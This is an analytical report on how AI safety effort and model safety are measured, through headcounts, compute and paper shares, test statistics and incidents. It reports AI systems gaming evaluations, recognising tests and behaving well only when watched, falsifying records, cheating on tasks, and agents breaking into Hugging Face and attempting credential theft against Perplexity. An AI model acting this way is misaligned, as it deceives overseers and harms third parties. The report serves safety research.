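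The July figures come from a study of about 1,080 postings at the two companies. It describes the kinds of safety work they were hiring for, such as research on behavioural risk at Anthropic and systemic risk at OpenAI. Pierguido Iezzi, who presented the study, doubts that anyone could build an equally rigorous dataset for other developers, because they publish their vacancies so differently. That rules out a comparison with Google DeepMind or the Chinese companies. Postings are probably most useful for following one company over time, with its listings sorted by the same rules each month. A steady fall in the share of safety jobs would be worth asking about, though it wouldn't prove that the safety team was shrinking.

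### What one person can do

Even an exact count would give equal weight to people whose contributions differ greatly. McAleese's list includes five FTEs at a Harvard student group and five at Meta's superintelligence safety team. A researcher's output also depends on computing power for experiments, and doctoral students usually have far less of it than employees of large AI companies.

Comparisons with other fields have the same limitation, since they show how small the AI safety field is but not how many people the problem needs. Qureshi compares the few thousand people working on AI risk with the 3,000–4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. A comment under McAleese's post illustrates how widely the number of people needed can vary, from about 400,000 for the Apollo programme to one for the law of universal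 gravitation.

Olson reports that one person was the main author of the long document setting out Claude's values, and treats this as a sign of low investment. She also mentions that a core team of about a dozen at DeepMind did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize. The second example weakens the first, because it shows that a very small team can be enough. A low headcount is a much stronger reason to worry about work that needs many people, such as reviewing thousands of training environments, than about work that depends on a few good ideas.

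### When AI agents do the research

AI systems have begun to do some safety research, and no headcount includes them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, the "automated alignment researchers", then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum where the others could build on it. The agents were not allowed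 to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score for each safety benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed a fraction of 0.5 of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so a method couldn't succeed if it neglected one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

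The agents improved on the original model for all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting new runs from a human idea did not improve their results.

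The contest favoured the agents. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

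The amount of labour was also closer than the headline suggests. Five agents worked for 6.4 hours each, a total of 32 agent-hours. The people produced about four ideas per behaviour, at up to eight hours each, so they worked at most about 34 hours. The price differed much more, at roughly $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person. The $4 covers only the use of the language model. An earlier project, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, put the cost at $22 an hour including model training, still a small fraction of the human rate.

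In that earlier project, a weak model had to teach a stronger one. Two researchers spent seven days recovering 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. Nine agents then recovered 97% in five days. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The newer study includes one test closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

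At 48 hours each, five of these agents on each of ten behaviours would work a total of 2,400 hours, which is about a year and a quarter of full-time work for one person. A headcount would include only the three authors, and even they would be hard to classify, because one was on Anthropic's fellowship programme, one was at the University of California, Berkeley, and one worked at Anthropic.

Converting agent-hours into FTEs would also assume that agents can do the whole job. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, where a program can check whether a method works. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. Adding such agents would make the safety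 workforce look larger while making people wrongly confident in its results. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitoring also flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, although none of these became a reported method.

Capability researchers also use agents. Epoch AI finds that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. If agents double each safety researcher's output and triple each capability researcher's, a company with 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers will still report a ratio of one to ten, but the ratio of work done will be one to fifteen. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect agents to help capability research more: feedback is easier to get there, whereas some of the hardest safety failures may appear only after an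 agent has been working for days.

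## Do shares of spending, computing power and papers compare better?

A share measures safety and capability in the same unit, so nobody has to work out how to convert researchers into benchmark points. For example, if a company spends $5 on safety for every $95 on capability, its safety share is 5%. People can also use shares to compare a small company with a large one. Unlike a headcount, a share of money or computing power includes the AI agents that now do some of the research, because the company pays for the chips they run on.

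Even with a common unit, someone has to decide which work is safety, which is capability and which is neither. Those choices can change the share more than a real change in the work would.

A share also leaves out the amount. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If safety research's share of that spending had fallen from 20% in 2023 to 1% now, its funding would still have grown from $87 million to about $400 million a year. The amount is therefore a better guide than the share to what a company's safety researchers can afford to do, though the share is a better guide to the company's priorities.

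### Ratios of spending

GLOBAÏA's *Faster Than Oversight*, a website that tracks trends in AI, puts capability spending in 2025 at about 700 to 1,400 times safety spending. The lower figure counts only private investment in AI as capability spending. The higher one adds all the capital spending of the big technology companies, which must be about as large as the private investment, since the ratio doubles.

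Neither total is a good measure of what developers spend on making AI more capable. Private investment includes money for start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Capital spending includes offices and warehouses as well as data centres, and the data centres are used for many purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, most of it used by organisations other than the leading developers. Some of it runs systems that recommend advertisements. Adding the two totals can also count the same computing twice. If OpenAI raises money and spends it on renting chips from Microsoft, private investment includes the money raised and capital spending includes Microsoft's data centre.

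The safety side is GLOBAÏA's own estimate, and it affects the ratio just as much. If capability spending were $350 billion and safety spending $500 million, the ratio would be 700:1. With a safety estimate of $1 billion it would be 350:1, and with $250 million it would be 1,400:1. An error of a factor of two is easy to make because charity grants and the budgets of government institutes are fairly visible, but safety salaries and computing inside AI companies are not. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. It has no category for safety, and it can't separate out staff spending for Anthropic.

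Without such a category, it is hard to check spending against the best-known proposal for a safety share. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that large technology companies and public funders should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The same month, scientists from China and several Western countries met at Ditchley Park in England and also asked leading developers to commit a third of their AI research and development to safety.

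The proposals to spend a third of research budgets on safety imply a ratio of 2:1. This is not directly comparable with 700:1, because GLOBAÏA's range includes investment of every kind and, at the upper end, buildings. A company could meet the proposal in full and hardly change GLOBAÏA's ratio, because its spending on data centres would still count towards capability. The 700:1 figure is fair evidence that the world spends vastly more on AI than on making AI safe, but poor evidence of how AI developers divide their research.

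### What Anthropic's 6% and 12% include

Computing power is a better unit of comparison than money, partly because companies already keep records of what their chips are running. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). In September 2026 the company published figures on its own use of computing power as one of three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

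Between 6% and 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Scripps News both wrongly report the figure as a share of all of Anthropic's computing resources and describe the work as "safety monitoring". Anthropic reports on the monitoring of its agents separately.

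In the week of 13–20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of all the computing power used for AI research and development. The 12% is safety's share of only the part used for research by AI agents, so the two figures are not the ends of a range. If the agents' research had used a quarter of the total, for example, its safety work would have taken 3% of the total. The other 3% would have come from the remaining three quarters, where safety's share would have been only 4%.

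The choice of total matters a good deal. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by moving chips from capability research to other uses such as serving customers, and they want companies to publish how they divide their chips. Their invented example of such a disclosure has these main entries:

| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
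| Research that improves capability | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The last 2% is also customer use, but it feeds back into training. If all the "other research" is safety work, this company could truthfully report that safety makes up 4% of its total computing power, 6% of its research, or 8% of its total computing power with the misuse classifiers included. Two companies that did the same work could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of two.

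A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 chips a company has for research, and a training run uses 50. If the run ends and those 50 chips sit idle for a week, the safety share of the chips in use rises from 6% to 12%, though nobody has done any more safety research. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would at least show such jumps.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A team that reads transcripts for signs of deception, for example, may use very few chips. Safety research could therefore use 6% of the chips but a larger share of the staff or budget, so the 6% figure does not show that Anthropic falls 27 percentage points short of the one-third proposal.

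Even so, the figure shows how much a spending ratio can leave out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), most of Anthropic's spending on computing went to research and training in 2025. If half of the nearly $10 billion it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 went to the same uses, and the week in July was typical, safety research used about $300 million of computing in three months. A safety total built from grants and public budgets would include none of this. Within Anthropic's research computing, the ratio of other work to safety is about 16:1.

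### Can anyone check a share of computing power?

Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If OpenAI gave 6% of that to safety, the safety share would be about 104,000 H100s. The interval is 940,000 H100s wide, so nobody could work out the safety share by estimating the total and subtracting everything else.

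Auditors with access to a company's records could do much better. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company would log every job with its owner, chip type, code and data. A mixture of AI systems and people would classify the jobs, an outside auditor would verify the result, and the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects not classified as capability research. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all computing power, that is accurate enough to verify a cut in capability research from 64% to 20%, but not to verify a safety share that is itself only about 6%.

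### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the team, though their account fits what Leike said publicly.

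OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured when it made the promise in 2023, though many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all its computing power. Because the amount was fixed while the company went on growing, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given safety a rapidly shrinking share. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If "secured" meant roughly the capacity in use at the end of 2023, the pledge was for 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The pledge would have been larger if "secured" also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. It is also unclear whether the team was to have the full 20% throughout the four years or to use up that quantity gradually.

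### How researchers find the safety papers

Anyone can count papers, but it is hard to decide which ones are about safety. Researchers have four main ways to do it.

A keyword search takes little effort, but it can pick up a paper on using AI for road safety and miss one on robustness that never contains the word "safety". Citation clustering avoids this by grouping papers that cite one another and then looking for the groups around well-known safety papers, though it tends to miss safety papers that mostly cite work on capability. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses this method. Reading and labelling papers by hand is probably the most accurate method, but it is practical only for small collections.

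For large collections, researchers can use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples or, in the case of a language model, follows a written definition. When safety papers are rare, even a low rate of false positives can inflate their measured share. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 papers are about safety. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would count 1,800 safety papers and 1,960 that aren't about safety. It would report a safety share of 3.8%, nearly twice the true 2%.

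### Three counts of safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory, also at Georgetown, has the widest coverage. It found that safety accounts for 2% of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The figure was 5% for papers by American authors. The Observatory counts a paper as safety research only if safety is its main subject, which excludes papers on other subjects that end with a short impact assessment. It also leaves out all non-English research, as *The state of global AI research* explains, and so misses much of China's output.

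In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied five AI companies and six American universities. They searched for papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, using keywords such as "language model" and "transformer". They then used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify those on "safety and reliability". This category covers both technical and policy research, including work on products already in use.

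*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used a much narrower definition. The paper, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covered only technical research on developing AI without large-scale accidents or misuse, and only at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Count | Research covered | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
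| Emerging Technology Observatory | AI papers by American authors, 2017–2021 | About 8,600 of 172,621 | 5% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439 | 12.5% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | Not calculated |

The share in the second row is higher largely because Strauss and colleagues divide by papers on generative AI alone, while the Observatory divides by all AI research, including robotics and older kinds of image recognition. The difference doesn't come from finding more safety papers. The Observatory credits Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford with 646, 452 and 445 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 1,543 in total, less any they wrote together. Strauss and colleagues found 795 at those three universities and three others combined, over a slightly shorter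 period.

Even the 12.5% share is uncertain. Strauss and colleagues list 6,104 generative AI papers from universities and 2,157 from companies, a sum of 8,261. The total of 9,439 is higher by 1,178, exactly the number of safety papers, so either the two lists leave out the safety papers or the total counts them twice. If it counts them twice, the share is 14.3%. Companies have a higher safety share than universities either way, at 15% against 12% in the first case and 18% against 13% in the second.

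The choice of database can matter more than any of this. Strauss and colleagues took most of their data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue that contains no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect Anthropic's research from its website. A count based on OpenAlex alone would leave out one of the world's best-known safety research groups.

Growth is also hard to interpret. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 9 safety papers in machine learning in 2019 and 954 in 2026. A safety organisation or funder that the analysis tracks was behind 5 of the 9 and 150 of the 954, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations that headcounts usually cover. The count doesn't show whether these researchers took up new problems or began to use the word "safety" for work they would have done anyway.

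### The papers that companies don't publish

The safety share of papers also depends on what companies choose to release. Suppose safety makes up 20 of the 100 projects a company completes every year, or 20%, and the other 80 are on capabilities. If the company publishes all of its safety work and half of its capability work, safety accounts for 20 of its 60 papers, or 33%. If competition then leads it to publish only a quarter of its capability work, that share rises to 50%.

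Strauss and colleagues point out that companies increasingly keep their research findings internal. Capability results are the most obvious to withhold, since a rival could copy them, and withholding them makes safety's share of published papers look too high. But companies also have a reason to withhold some safety results, such as evidence that a popular product harms its users, which makes the share look too low. Overall, the published share is probably too high, though nobody outside the companies can measure the bias.

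Published outputs also differ greatly in size. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses blog posts to compare Anthropic with OpenAI and tentatively suggests that, judged on recent output alone, people might rank the two equally on safety. It describes its biggest flaw as treating every output as the same unit, so a short product post counts as much as a year of experiments. It suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help a little. Strauss and colleagues instead divide each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This is fairer to the institutions, but it doesn't distinguish a large project from a small one.

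### Work that serves both safety and capability

All three shares are hard to measure when research makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions is the classic example. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The trained models were also more truthful and less likely to produce toxic text. The technique was both an advance in alignment and a large part of what made chatbots worth paying for.

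Suppose that a company uses 100 units of computing power for research. It spends 70 on work that only improves capability, 20 on work that helps capability and safety equally, 6 on work that mostly helps safety and 4 on work that helps only safety. Its safety share then depends on the rule for mixed work:

| Rule | Safety share | Capability to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Any benefit to capability makes it capability work | 4% | 24:1 |
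| Work that helps both equally is capability work | 10% | 9:1 |
| Half of the work that helps both equally is safety work | 20% | 4:1 |
| Any benefit to safety makes it safety work | 30% | 2.3:1 |

Dean and Larsen use the first rule. Anthropic's rule is close to the second. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted as capability any computing power that advanced safety and capability equally. That is why it calls its 6% conservative. Anthropic would probably still have to report a lower figure under Dean and Larsen's rule. Under the last rule, the imaginary company would come close to the one-third proposal without changing any of its research.

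The best rule for classifying work as safety or capability research depends on what the figure is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that governments or companies could use to limit capability research. They would rather mislabel harmless work as capability than let capability work escape the limit, because companies would have a strong incentive to redescribe their projects. They also think it matters little how the definition treats work that needs little computing power. Both choices make sense for slowing AI down, but a measure of a company's safety research based on them would be too low and would neglect work that relies more on people than on chips.

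Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, count mixed work as alignment research. Their alignment category includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, which are also the standard methods for turning a raw language model into a product. They conclude that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing before release. A stricter rule for mixed work would classify some of that alignment research as product development.

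## Why is safety harder to score than ability?

Staff, chips and papers are inputs or outputs of safety research. Finding out whether AI systems themselves are safe requires testing them, and safety test results are harder to interpret than ability test results, even when both tests are well made.

Safety is harder to score partly because a single good result proves less about it. A model that proves a theorem once can prove that theorem, even if it failed many times before, but one refusal to help a poisoner doesn't show that a model will always refuse. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish capabilities from propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried, and a propensity if it tends to behave in a certain way. A model may know how to make a weapon and still have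 no tendency to explain it. A claim that a model is safe covers its behaviour in every situation it will meet, and a handful of those situations may account for most of the harm.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model passes all of *n* safety tests, and that the tests are independent random samples of its real use. If its true failure rate is *p*, it has a probability of 1 − p of passing each test and (1 − p)ⁿ of passing them all. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

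(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, *n* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand such tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure.

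A thousand test problems are enough to support most claims about ability. If a model solves 500 of them, its score is 50% with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Capability metrics mostly measure success at tasks a model completes fairly often, but many safety claims concern failures so rare that an ordinary test would probably contain none.

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Such low rates matter because aircraft fly so many hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates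 that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and a short conversation takes seconds. This makes three million short tests practical. But developers also have to judge the results, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than running the tests. A person who spent five minutes on each of three million transcripts would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. An AI judge is much faster, but if it always overlooks one kind of failure, three million clean results are no evidence that the model avoids that failure.

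Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower as a system improves, because the faults that cause frequent errors show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Replacing one AI model with the next is a much bigger change than a repair. The old model's clean record is some evidence about its successor, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

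Many safety claims don't need such low failure rates. If the worst outcome is a rude reply, a failure rate of 0.3% may be acceptable and a thousand tests may be enough. The rule requires the most tests for rare and severe failures, which are what worry people most about advanced AI.

### Attackers don't choose prompts at random

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers could not predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a similar argument about tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask a model what it would do. An AI agent at work might have to piece together the same situation from emails, chat messages and files, and it can act on its conclusion. They concede that the evidence that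 models behave differently in the two settings is still preliminary.

The difference between scoring safety and scoring ability is greatest when someone is looking for a model's weak points. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse the prompt and post it online. The failure rate among people who copy it may be close to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed, because their attempts all depend on what the attacker found.

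Tests can also fail to be independent. If a developer writes 20 prompts and rewords each one 50 times, the 1,000 tests may contain little more information than the original 20. Passing all 20 independent tests is compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

Combining two safeguards, such as a model's own refusals and a separate program that checks its answers, may not remove the need for millions of tests, because their failures may not be independent. If each safeguard passes 3,000 tests without a failure, one could say that each misses fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000. Both should then miss the same request less than about once in a million, but only if they fail independently. Aviation engineers had hoped to reach similarly low failure rates by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Butler and Finelli found the assumption of independent failures problematic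 and argued that experiments could not confirm it at very low failure rates. The same doubt applies to AI safeguards, since a request in an unusual language or code might get past both. In the worst case, the combined failure rate is as high as one in 1,000.

Developers can add other kinds of evidence to their test results and set out the whole argument in a safety case. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, though still not enough for the most demanding uses.

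### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Existing safety benchmarks test only a small part of what a model might do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 of them, classifies 170 as covering only known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Only two could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most of the benchmarks (143) test a single reply to a single prompt, so they can't detect a failure that develops over a long conversation. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

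Most of the benchmarks also treat all failures alike. The review found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. A model that fails ten times by swearing could therefore get a worse score than one that fails once by helping someone make poison.

Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. The review suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After this adjustment, failures come to about 11 per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate or toxicity, so a gap of less than three percentage points becomes a sixfold difference.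 The adjusted figures still count only the requests that get through and don't measure their effect, which depends on what people do with the answers.

### How much protection is enough?

As Barak's point about rising stakes implies, the same safety score can be adequate for one model and inadequate for another. Refusing 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon may be enough for a model with no more information than a school textbook, but not for one that can guide someone through making one.

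Safety is therefore better expressed as a margin:

safety margin = protection achieved − protection needed.

One way to put numbers on this is to count factors of ten. A failure rate of one in 1,000 gives a protection of 3, and one in 10,000 gives 4. The protection needed is

log₁₀(dangerous requests × harm per failure / tolerable harm).

Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 units of harm a year from a model, and that a company replaces the model with a more capable one:

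| | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests a year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Protection achieved | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Protection needed | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Safety margin | +1.0 | −0.7 |

The successor fails half as often as the earlier model, so it would do better on any benchmark that measures the failure rate. But it causes five times the tolerable harm, while the earlier model causes a tenth of it.

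How safe a model needs to be also depends on how many people use it. The same review tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the reviewers estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. They had to assume how often teenagers ask for such advice, so the estimate is only illustrative.

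The protection a model needs can also fall. If software companies fix the flaws that a model could exploit, each failure of the model's safeguards does less harm, and the margin improves with no change to the model.

The margin is much harder to measure than the failure rate. Nobody has good data on the harm per failure for a disaster that hasn't happened, and how much harm is tolerable is a political question. Engineers often deal with this uncertainty by building in a safety factor, for example by making a bridge several times as strong as the expected load requires. The review suggests that AI developers do something similar by treating the failure rate on a benchmark as the lowest plausible rate in use and allowing for a higher one. This is sensible, but the size of the allowance would still be a matter of judgement.

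### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may be able to pass it by behaving well only until the test is over, whereas a model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems.

This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can grow without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stretch of training meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model, before it had any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tasks. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published this result in September 2025. On capability tests, the corresponding share stayed at zero.

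Later training made some results harder to interpret. In one test where o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty, its rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between a late stage of capability training and the model's release. The share of attempts in which it reasoned in writing about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The test score is the same whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to mention the grading, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that either is possible.

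A model can also recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, interpretability tools revealed Anthropic's Mythos model doing this. Counts of how often models mention a test therefore probably underestimate how often they recognise one.

Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

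The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. In a follow-up experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered its score. The study covers only six models and matches test cases to real ones only approximately.

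A smaller experiment had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced the share from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison uses one task.

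If evaluation awareness raises one model's score, lowers another's and hardly affects a third's, nobody can correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. It also distorts trends, because awareness changes over time. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. A change in their safety scores over those months could reflect better behaviour, greater awareness or both.

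OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that a model's awareness of being tested could lead the company to overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so the next generation may recognize a test environment that the last one did not. Even simulations based on real conversations can be detected when the simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

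Developers therefore have to keep making their safety tests more realistic, which makes scores harder to compare over time. Capability researchers can link an old benchmark to a new one through models tested on both. This works less well for safety tests because a newer model may recognize the old one as a test, in which case its score no longer measures the same thing as the older models' scores.

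Outside checks may help. Transluce, an AI research organisation, has agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### What incident counts measure

If tests are unreliable, one could look at what goes wrong in real use instead. But the rising incident counts depend on much more than how dangerous the systems are:

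recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose that over a year people use AI twice as much and each use becomes half as risky, so the number of incidents stays the same. If better monitoring also doubles the share of incidents that people notice, and new rules double the share of those that companies disclose, the recorded count rises fourfold even though each use became safer.

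The disclosures of 2026 show how much safety records depend on someone noticing that an AI was involved. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Without that finding, the attack might have been recorded as an ordinary hack.

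Investigating one incident can also uncover others. In early December, the AI search company Perplexity said that an autonomous AI agent had spent two weeks trying to steal its credentials for a cloud service. Perplexity's controls blocked the attack, but its investigation also exposed breaches at two other companies, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI. A database might record zero, one or three incidents, depending on its rules, such as whether failed attacks count, and on whether Perplexity chose to investigate.

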